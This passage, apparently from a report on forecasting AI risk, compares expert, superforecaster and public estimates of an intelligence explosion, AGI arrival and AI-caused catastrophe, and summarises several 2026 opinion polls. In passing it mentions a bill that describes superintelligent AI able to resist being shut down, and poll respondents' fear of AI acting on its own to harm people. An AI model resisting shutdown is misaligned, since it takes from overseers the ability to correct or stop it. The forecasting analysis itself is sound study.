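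*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites a May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting what AI will be able to do, so his 60% is not directly comparable to the experts' 20%. A system that could build its successor might still fail to triple the pace of progress if it lacked the compute to test its ideas.

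Newer evidence indicates how close AI is to the ability that moved the superforecasters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at tasks of up to about 40 hours. In a comparison of AI research decisions in April 2026, the model did better than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Forty hours is a working week, so these results don't meet the month-long condition, but they come much closer to it than RE-Bench does.

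### The chance of extreme events

METR was very unsure where faster AI progress would lead, so for the second half of the study it chose four events that would indicate extremely rapid growth or instability. These included a doubling of world energy consumption within a year, a halving of it within a year, and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19.

For all four events, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The experts' estimates were at least 36 times as high as the superforecasters', whereas their estimate for a threefold acceleration was only two and a half times as high.

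Experts and superforecasters still disagreed when they assumed that AI progress would speed up threefold or even tenfold. Both groups raised their estimates considerably and by similar proportions, but the superforecasters had started so low that their estimates stayed small. In a hypothetical example, if each person's estimate doubled, an expert might go from 20% to 40% and a superforecaster from 0.4% to 0.8%, so the expert's estimate would still be fifty times as high.

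The medians limit how dangerous a typical superforecaster could have thought the acceleration. Suppose a superforecaster gave it an 8% chance and gave one of the events 0.5%. Even if that event could happen only after a threefold acceleration, its probability given the acceleration could be no higher than 0.5% divided by 8%, or about 6%. An expert who answered 20% and 18% could consistently have put that probability as high as 90%.

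So these two groups disagreed much more about the outcome term in the formula than about the explosion term. Evidence that AI can do research might persuade superforecasters that progress will accelerate without making them much more worried.

### Why they disagreed about the consequences

The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy consumption massively. The superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such effects, because of technical and physical barriers and human intervention.

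Their reasoning about energy was the most concrete. They thought doubling energy use in one year would take unlikely breakthroughs in both producing and distributing energy, and it has almost never grown that fast. Many doubted that even advanced AI could expand production so quickly. A few thought only nuclear fusion could plausibly do it, and that a lack of other infrastructure might hold fusion back. The group's median probability of such a doubling before 2045 was 0.35%.

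These objections are strong if people have to build the power stations on Earth, but weaker if AI could run robots that build more robots and eventually put solar panels in space, where a panel receives about eight times as much light. Nothing in physics seems to rule this out, but that doesn't show it would happen by 2045. Much of the disagreement may depend on whether forecasters start from what has happened before or from what is physically possible.

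Some of the gap may also come from how people interpreted the question. Someone who equated threefold acceleration with AGI was judging a much stranger world than someone who pictured better versions of today's models. But if that explained the whole gap, asking people to assume a tenfold acceleration should have narrowed it, because that is harder to picture as ordinary progress.

Past accuracy doesn't favour either side. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters made some large errors about AI. In 2022, their median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, but it happened in 2025. They no longer always expect slower progress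 than experts do. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters on a larger panel in 2026 expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. None of these questions tested how well either group can predict a global disaster.

### How much weight the results can bear

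With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth highest answers, so one or two people could move it a long way. If the eight had been a random sample of all such experts, the range from their second-lowest to their second-highest answer would have about a 93% chance of containing the median of the whole group. That range could be very wide, because participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. METR called the results only suggestive, warned that some of the medians were fragile, and wanted to understand the disagreement better before expanding the study.

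The gap over consequences is probably not an accident of this sample, though, because an earlier project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, found a similar one. For that project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The organisers had chosen people for their disagreement, so the size of the gap shows little about how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general. But the sceptics' figure is close to the 0.15% chance of extinction by 2100 that the pilot's superforecasters gave as an intuitive estimate.

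The experts' 18% is not an estimate of existential risk. A doubling of world energy use could come from an economic boom and need not be harmful. A halving would probably mean a collapse, but humanity might recover from it. COVID-19 killed millions of people, far fewer than the roughly 800 million deaths that the 2022 tournament required for a "catastrophe". An expert could give each of these events a high probability and still think extinction very unlikely.

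A threefold acceleration is also milder than most definitions of an intelligence explosion, such as AI Impacts' definition, which uses a tenfold acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers whether the first systems that can fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months. A forecaster should give either outcome a lower probability by 2029 than a tripling of AI progress.

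The estimates are too low for a question about 2075 because they only cover the years to 2029. Anyone who gave a threefold acceleration an 8% chance by 2029 must give it at least that chance by 2075, and might well give it 80%, since it would have another 46 years to happen.

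## The expert and superforecaster panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has put questions about AI to far larger groups than the 18 people in the pilot study, first in its 2022 tournament and since June 2025 through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Panel members answer a new set of questions, or "wave", about once a month. Their answers from April to June 2026 are among the most recent expert estimates of when AGI will arrive and how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity.

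### The 2022 tournament

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest in nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or long-run risks in general. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the winner, so for distant dates the institute rewarded people who accurately predicted the other participants' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median probabilities for disasters caused by AI:

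| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

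The median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Secondary accounts sometimes give 6% and 1%, but those figures, from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, cover extinction from all causes.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely human extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The median answer was 6% among 23 AI experts and 1% among 78 superforecasters. In the tournament, the same people had given medians of about 2% and 0.225% for extinction caused by AI, so the institute concluded that assuming AGI more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate. But the follow-up question didn't specify a cause, and the tournament's medians for extinction from all causes were also 6% and 1%. Some of the increase may come from asking about extinction from any cause, not from assuming AGI.

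Recursive self-improvement came up in the teams' written arguments as a reason to expect both a sudden arrival of very advanced AI and a catastrophe, since an AI that kept improving itself might find methods of killing everyone that present systems lack. Sceptics replied that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to hunt them down.

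*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The gap between their forecasts may come partly from who took part, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

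Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, though that group contained only five people. The institute thinks this would be a reason to trust lower estimates if skill at predicting opinions goes with skill at predicting the distant future, but there is little evidence that it does. The superforecasters also had an advantage on this measure because they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

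### Who is on the panel

LEAP began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Of the experts, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. At most 45% of the experts build AI systems or study how they work, so the panel's medians reflect informed opinion in general more than the opinion of machine-learning researchers.

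The mix of professions among the panel's experts may matter less than it seems. In the first three waves, the institute found statistically significant differences between expert groups in only 32 of 408 comparisons on questions about AI progress, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Those comparisons didn't cover estimates of catastrophe, on which computer scientists and economists might differ more.

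The public sample is mostly people who were especially engaged in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but this can't remove the effect of their unusual interest in forecasting.

### The chance of AGI by 2075

For Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute set a demanding definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

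The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Experts also gave dates on the assumption that it would arrive by then. Their medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives a rough overall chance:

| By the year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
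| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of AGI by 2075 must lie between their figures for 2065 and 2100, which are roughly 60% and 80%. Spreading the 20-point difference evenly over those 35 years would give about 66%. Their estimate would probably be slightly higher, because they thought AGI more likely to arrive in a given year before 2065 than after it, and that yearly chance is unlikely to drop abruptly.

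The calculation is only approximate because it multiplies medians that may come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100. If it arrives by then, they give it a 90%, 40% and 75% chance of coming by 2065. Multiplying the two medians, 80% and 75%, gives 60%. But the experts' overall chances for 2065 are about 86%, 32% and 23%, with a median of 32%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the people most confident in AGI also expected it soonest. That is plausible, but checking it would require the individual answers.

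Panel members were forecasting whether more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, so their answers also include a guess about other people's judgement. The institute words the question this way to make a vague event checkable, but it plans to run the panel only through 2028.

The 60–80% figure is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of the arrival term in the formula. This is because an explosion requires only AI that is good at AI research, and a company could start one with a system it never sold. The figure is somewhat higher than Adamczewski's pooled estimate from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which reached 50% in 2073, but that survey's definitions included physical work.

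Superforecasters gave the same 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047, which implies a chance of about 40% by then. That is much higher than in 2022, when 33 superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2048 at 25%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The 2022 definition also required abilities in robotics, so part of the increase comes from the newer definition being easier to meet.

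In the same wave, the panel again answered a question from 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040 compared with past technologies. On average, experts gave an 11% chance to the highest level, a change comparable to the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. An intelligence explosion on the scale Good imagined would surely belong at that level, so these figures are rough upper limits on the chance the panel gives to such an explosion transforming the world by 2040. Both groups thought a change comparable to electricity most likely. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose more for superforecasters than for experts, which brought the two groups closer.

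### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Panelists answered once for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow and once for a world in which it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

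| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The estimated risk is about twelve times higher for 2030, and five times higher for the later dates, if rapid progress is assumed. Optimists and pessimists on the panel gave much the same explanation as Chan and colleagues, that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The panelists disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

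The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The institute also calculated how much of each person's total came from AI. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and 30% in the slow one. The typical expert therefore regards AI as the main catastrophic threat if progress is rapid, but not if it is slow.

The 10% is surprisingly low compared with the 2022 tournament, in which AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12% without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's experts are a broader group that includes many economists and policy specialists, which probably explains more of the difference than any change of opinion since 2022.

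For superforecasters and the public, the institute's summary gives estimates of a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median probability was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. In 2022, superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about AI killing hundreds of millions of people, so they seem to expect AI to do harm but doubt that it will be on that scale. Respondents most often expected errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks.

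Both experts and superforecasters also gave such an event, if it happens, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Combined with the experts' 62%, that implies a roughly 15% chance of the event by 2031. The risk specialists in the Delphi study, which also counted losses of more than $100 billion, gave up to 21.5% for catastrophes by 2030, so the two panels are not very far apart when the thresholds are similar.

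#### Rapid progress and an explosion

The rapid scenario specifies only what AI can do by the end of 2030. Developers could reach that level through steady work and larger data centres, without a feedback loop. An intelligence explosion could also begin in 2040, after a decade that the panel had classed as slow. The 10% is therefore the panel's estimate for a world with very capable AI by 2030, with or without an intelligence explosion. Experts might give a higher figure if the institute asked them to assume an explosion, because an explosion would leave even less time to adapt.

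The gap between the two columns also does not necessarily measure the harm that faster progress would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasts, which estimate what is likely if something happens, when people usually want to know what difference it would make. For example, rapid progress might be more likely under weak regulation or during a fierce race between states. Those conditions would be dangerous in themselves, so slowing AI down would not necessarily reduce the risk from 10% to 2%.

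#### Catastrophe and extinction

Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought extinction much less likely than such a catastrophe. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was just under a fifth. If the same proportions held for LEAP's experts, their 10% would correspond to about a 2% chance of extinction. This is only an illustration, since the institute asked different people four years earlier and the proportions could easily change in a world of rapid progress.

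The death toll also leaves out existential catastrophes that kill few people, such as permanent rule by machines or by a single regime. In response to another Wave 9 question, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least four of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two now. Panelists who expected this thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. This outcome would be existential only if it became permanent and worldwide.

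### The disputed scenario question

Combining the figures for slow and rapid progress into one overall estimate requires knowing how likely the panel thinks each scenario is. In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The first version of the institute's report presented the 23% as the probability of rapid progress.

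Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. titotal illustrates the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. They could also sensibly answer 20%, the share in the more likely case. Which answer is better depends on how the institute scores the forecasts, and few people would work that out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

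The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the format by arguing that researchers can score a forecast about votes, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress has been rapid. It also argued that the mistake affected one of 18 questions and none of the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but wanted the institute to also ask directly for the probability of each scenario.

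Bouchard separately objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. The institute replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Some panelists, by contrast, thought the slow scenario had already come true.

The 23% therefore can't serve as a weight for the Wave 9 figures. If the risk under moderate progress falls between the risks under the other two scenarios, the experts' overall estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 should be between 2% and 10%. The scenario question doesn't provide a reliable way to narrow that range.

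### Forecasts that events overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute ran Wave 4 of its survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025 to study the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the survey used performance on hard programming problems as one sign of how far AI could contribute to its own development. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

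A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them, so the number of problems that at least one model could solve grew by less than the top score did. The benchmark also tests contest programming, a much narrower skill than research. Even so, a five-year forecast that failed within weeks was badly wrong, and it concerned one of the abilities most relevant to automating AI research.

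Something similar almost happened during Wave 8. Panelists were forecasting the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

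The superforecasters' record on AI was already poor. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an account of its September 2025 accuracy study, lists the probabilities that the 2022 participants had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
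| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. When the institute scored individuals on all 38 questions with known outcomes, neither group did better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the existing trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, which is some reason to prefer the panel's medians to any one member's opinion.

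Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the 18 months to October 2026 and found the same order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd has a stake in this conclusion, since he is a member of LEAP and argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also scored his own forecasts, and his two clear misses both predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

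The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In LEAP's early waves, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. The machine-learning researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 had been further off. Their median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem was about 2054, according to Todd.

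People who follow AI closely and expect it to advance quickly have predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of them recruited through social media and an AI newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and for RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills (1.1 against 1.13). They slightly overestimated scores on one programming benchmark and underestimated them on tests of hacking and computer use.

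That success doesn't show that their early dates for AGI are right, because within the group, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast no better than those who expected it later. Even strong forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, published a forecast of the length of software task that AI would complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. By early March the forecast already looked clearly too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

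### From errors about capability to forecasts of harm

The panel's date of 2050 for AGI comes from groups whose recent forecasts were mostly too slow, so the 60–80% estimate for 2075 should be higher. A higher chance of rapid progress would also raise the overall risk, because the experts' estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid.

How dangerous capable AI would be is a separate question. A superforecaster who became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 could still give extinction by 2100 a probability of 1%, the median in the 2022 follow-up. AI's ability to solve famous mathematical problems doesn't show that it would try to kill people, or that it would succeed.

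The tournament's results don't help in choosing between high and low estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on long-term dangers and found correlations close to zero. There was no sign that the people most worried about extinction were also the best at predicting AI progress, which would have been a modest reason to listen to them. The test was weak, since only a few of the questions concerned AI.

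Forecasters also do not underestimate every kind of change. The 2022 participants expected technology for capturing carbon dioxide from the air to grow far more than it did. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Like predictions of catastrophe, those forecasts depend on how AI affects the world and not only on what it can do in a test. Their accuracy supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that social effects lag behind capability.

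There is also evidence in the other direction. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high" during 2025, and the company did. Many had doubted that models could give real help to people with only basic training. They were more accurate about the ratings for hacking and for models acting on their own, giving 60% and 65% to increases that happened. But these ratings measure what a model could help someone do, so forecasts of them are still forecasts of capability, though more closely related to harm than forecasts of scores on a mathematics benchmark.

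Later events are unlikely to settle the disagreement about extinction itself, because humanity's survival to 2100 would be consistent with both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Intermediate events are more useful for comparing the two groups, and the next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

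## What the public thinks

In September 2026, a majority of people polled in each of six Western countries said there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Such polls show how widely people worry about AI, but they are hard to compare with surveys of researchers. Most ask people to choose from descriptions such as "moderate", whereas the researchers gave percentages, and no poll seems to have asked about an intelligence explosion.

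### The six-country poll

The London firm Public First ran the poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September, less than a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put warnings of extinction in the news. According to Irtafax (2026), the firm surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

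Between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country rated the risk that AI would destroy humanity as "moderate", "significant" or "almost certain". On average, 12% chose "almost certain" and 25.8% chose "moderate". Between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or non-existent.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the answers of the 2,064 Americans, divided by their vote in the 2024 presidential election:

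| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | All US adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Total, moderate or higher | 63% | 61% | 72% |

Public First also asked whether AI company employees really believe that AI "will kill us all" or say so to market their products. Dima (2026) reports in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that in all six countries, more people thought the warnings were sincere than thought they were marketing. Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to call them marketing.

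Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, considers the results a typical technology panic. He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI, so those people had heard frightening stories about its future without feeling its benefits. Inexperience may explain some of the fear, but probably not all of it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, Americans under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI development than those over 60, although younger people presumably use AI more.

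The six countries also don't represent the world. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. The two polls don't contradict each other, because a person can like using AI and still fear where it is heading. But Gallup's result is a reason not to assume that people elsewhere share the mood in North America and Western Europe.

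### A pause or a slower pace

Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes a Public First poll that asked respondents to choose between pausing AI development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it to gain "significant benefits". Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, and support for continuing from about 31% to 40%.

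In the United States, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted to continue. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, but Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%. Nearly half of Trump voters also said the country should stay ahead in AI even if that meant taking risks. In Canada and the United Kingdom, 53% would rather fall behind than give up safety.

Three other polls gave Americans different choices. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers the Associated Press poll. The third is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

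| Poll | Question | In favour of less speed | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, 13–15 September | Pause or continue? | 48% pause | 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | Would slowing down be good or bad? | 55% good | 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | What should AI companies do? (four options) | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety; 47% slow down | At most 23% |
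| AP-NORC, October | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast | 27% about right; 8% too slow |

Americans seem readier to slow AI development than to stop it. When Public First offered only a pause or continued development, fewer than half chose the pause. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as well as stopping, 77% chose one of the two, mostly slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference for slowing over stopping, based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but Americans were also optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

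Fear of losing a job and fear of dangerous robots are both reasons to answer "too fast", and neither requires a belief in extinction. A truck driver told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned the robots in *Terminator*.

### Superintelligence and self-improving AI

In early September, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Supporters included 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans.

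Data for Progress published the results the day after Coxon resigned, so it must have done most or all of the interviews before his warning. A majority of voters therefore probably supported such a ban already. But the bill describes superintelligent AI as able both to surpass human cognition and to resist attempts to shut it down. Few people would want to build a machine they couldn't switch off, and a voter could support banning one without thinking anyone was close to building it.

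A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey about "superhuman AI". For this survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 about the benefits and risks of such systems, when they might arrive, and who should govern them. A sponsor with a position to promote can affect which questions are asked and how they are worded, even when the sample is sound, so surveys like these need more caution than one by a pollster with no stake in the answer.

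No representative poll of the public seems to have covered self-improving AI or an intelligence explosion, so the polls don't provide estimates for any of the three terms in the formula.

### Whether opinion moved after the summer's incidents

Ipsos and Quinnipiac each repeated a poll question, which is the only way to tell whether the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings changed people's minds. Neither question was about extinction.

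The share of Americans who told Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollster began asking in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The August figure may also include some reaction to the break-in, because OpenAI disclosed it during the summer.

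In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% of respondents in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the March figure was 11 points higher than in April 2025.

General attitudes to AI therefore changed little over the summer, even though 69% of Americans told Ipsos they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Fear of extinction could still have grown. Someone who in March expected AI to do more harm than good because of lost jobs or fake videos would have given Quinnipiac the same answer in September, even if they had since come to fear extinction too.

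Answers to different pollsters' questions about extinction are a poor guide to how opinion has changed. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Public First's figure in September was 63%. If these figures were comparable, fear would have fallen by more than a third in three years and then more than doubled in a summer. Differences in wording and in who answered are a much more likely explanation for the gaps between them.

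### Why "moderate risk" is not a percentage

People can call a risk "moderate" with very different probabilities in mind. One person might call a 3% chance of AI killing everyone a moderate risk because the loss would be so great, while another might not use the phrase for anything below 30%. The 63% of Americans who saw at least a moderate risk could therefore include many who would give the same 5% or 10% as the typical machine-learning researcher, and some who would give less.

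"Almost certain" is less ambiguous, since few people would use it for a probability under 90%. The 17% of Americans who chose it evidently hold a more extreme view than most researchers, although some may have answered without much thought, as happens in any online poll.

Some organisations have official schemes that assign a range of numbers to each verbal probability. Respondents to opinion polls usually have no such scheme, and even a published one doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that interpretations agreed with such a scheme better when people saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. People who saw numbers also distinguished better between low and high probabilities.

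Poll results also depend on the answers offered. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked the public how likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 years and within 50 years, with "not at all likely" as the lowest option. That option was chosen by 66% for 10 years and 46% for 50 years, so the median answer for 50 years was the next category up, "only slightly likely". The 50-year period ends in 2073, closer to 2075 than the period in any of the other polls. Respondents seem much less worried than those Public First polled in 2026, but people may have changed their minds in three years, and "slightly likely" and "moderate risk" could describe the same belief.

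*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question AI Impacts had asked researchers about extinction or severe disempowerment for the audience at an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. The mean was 50.5% for the audience and 16.2% for the researchers. This is weak evidence about the general public, because people chose to attend and were probably more worried than most. They also picked from bands instead of writing a number, and the question included an added remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded".

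### The experiment with percentages and odds

People's answers can also change enormously when the question does ask for a number. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in a survey that accompanied its 2022 tournament, and published the results in 2023. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%, close to the 3% among the tournament's AI experts.

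The institute then asked people from the same sample to fill in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". It gave them ten examples, which ranged from a coin landing on tails (1 in 2) to rare events, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) or a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians collapsed:

| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
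| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the numbers a question brings to mind. People who think in percentages often use whole numbers, so 1% may seem a natural way to write "very unlikely". People who have just read about the chances of being struck by lightning or of a newborn becoming president have much smaller numbers in mind. The median answer put extinction from AI at a third as likely as a given newborn becoming president.

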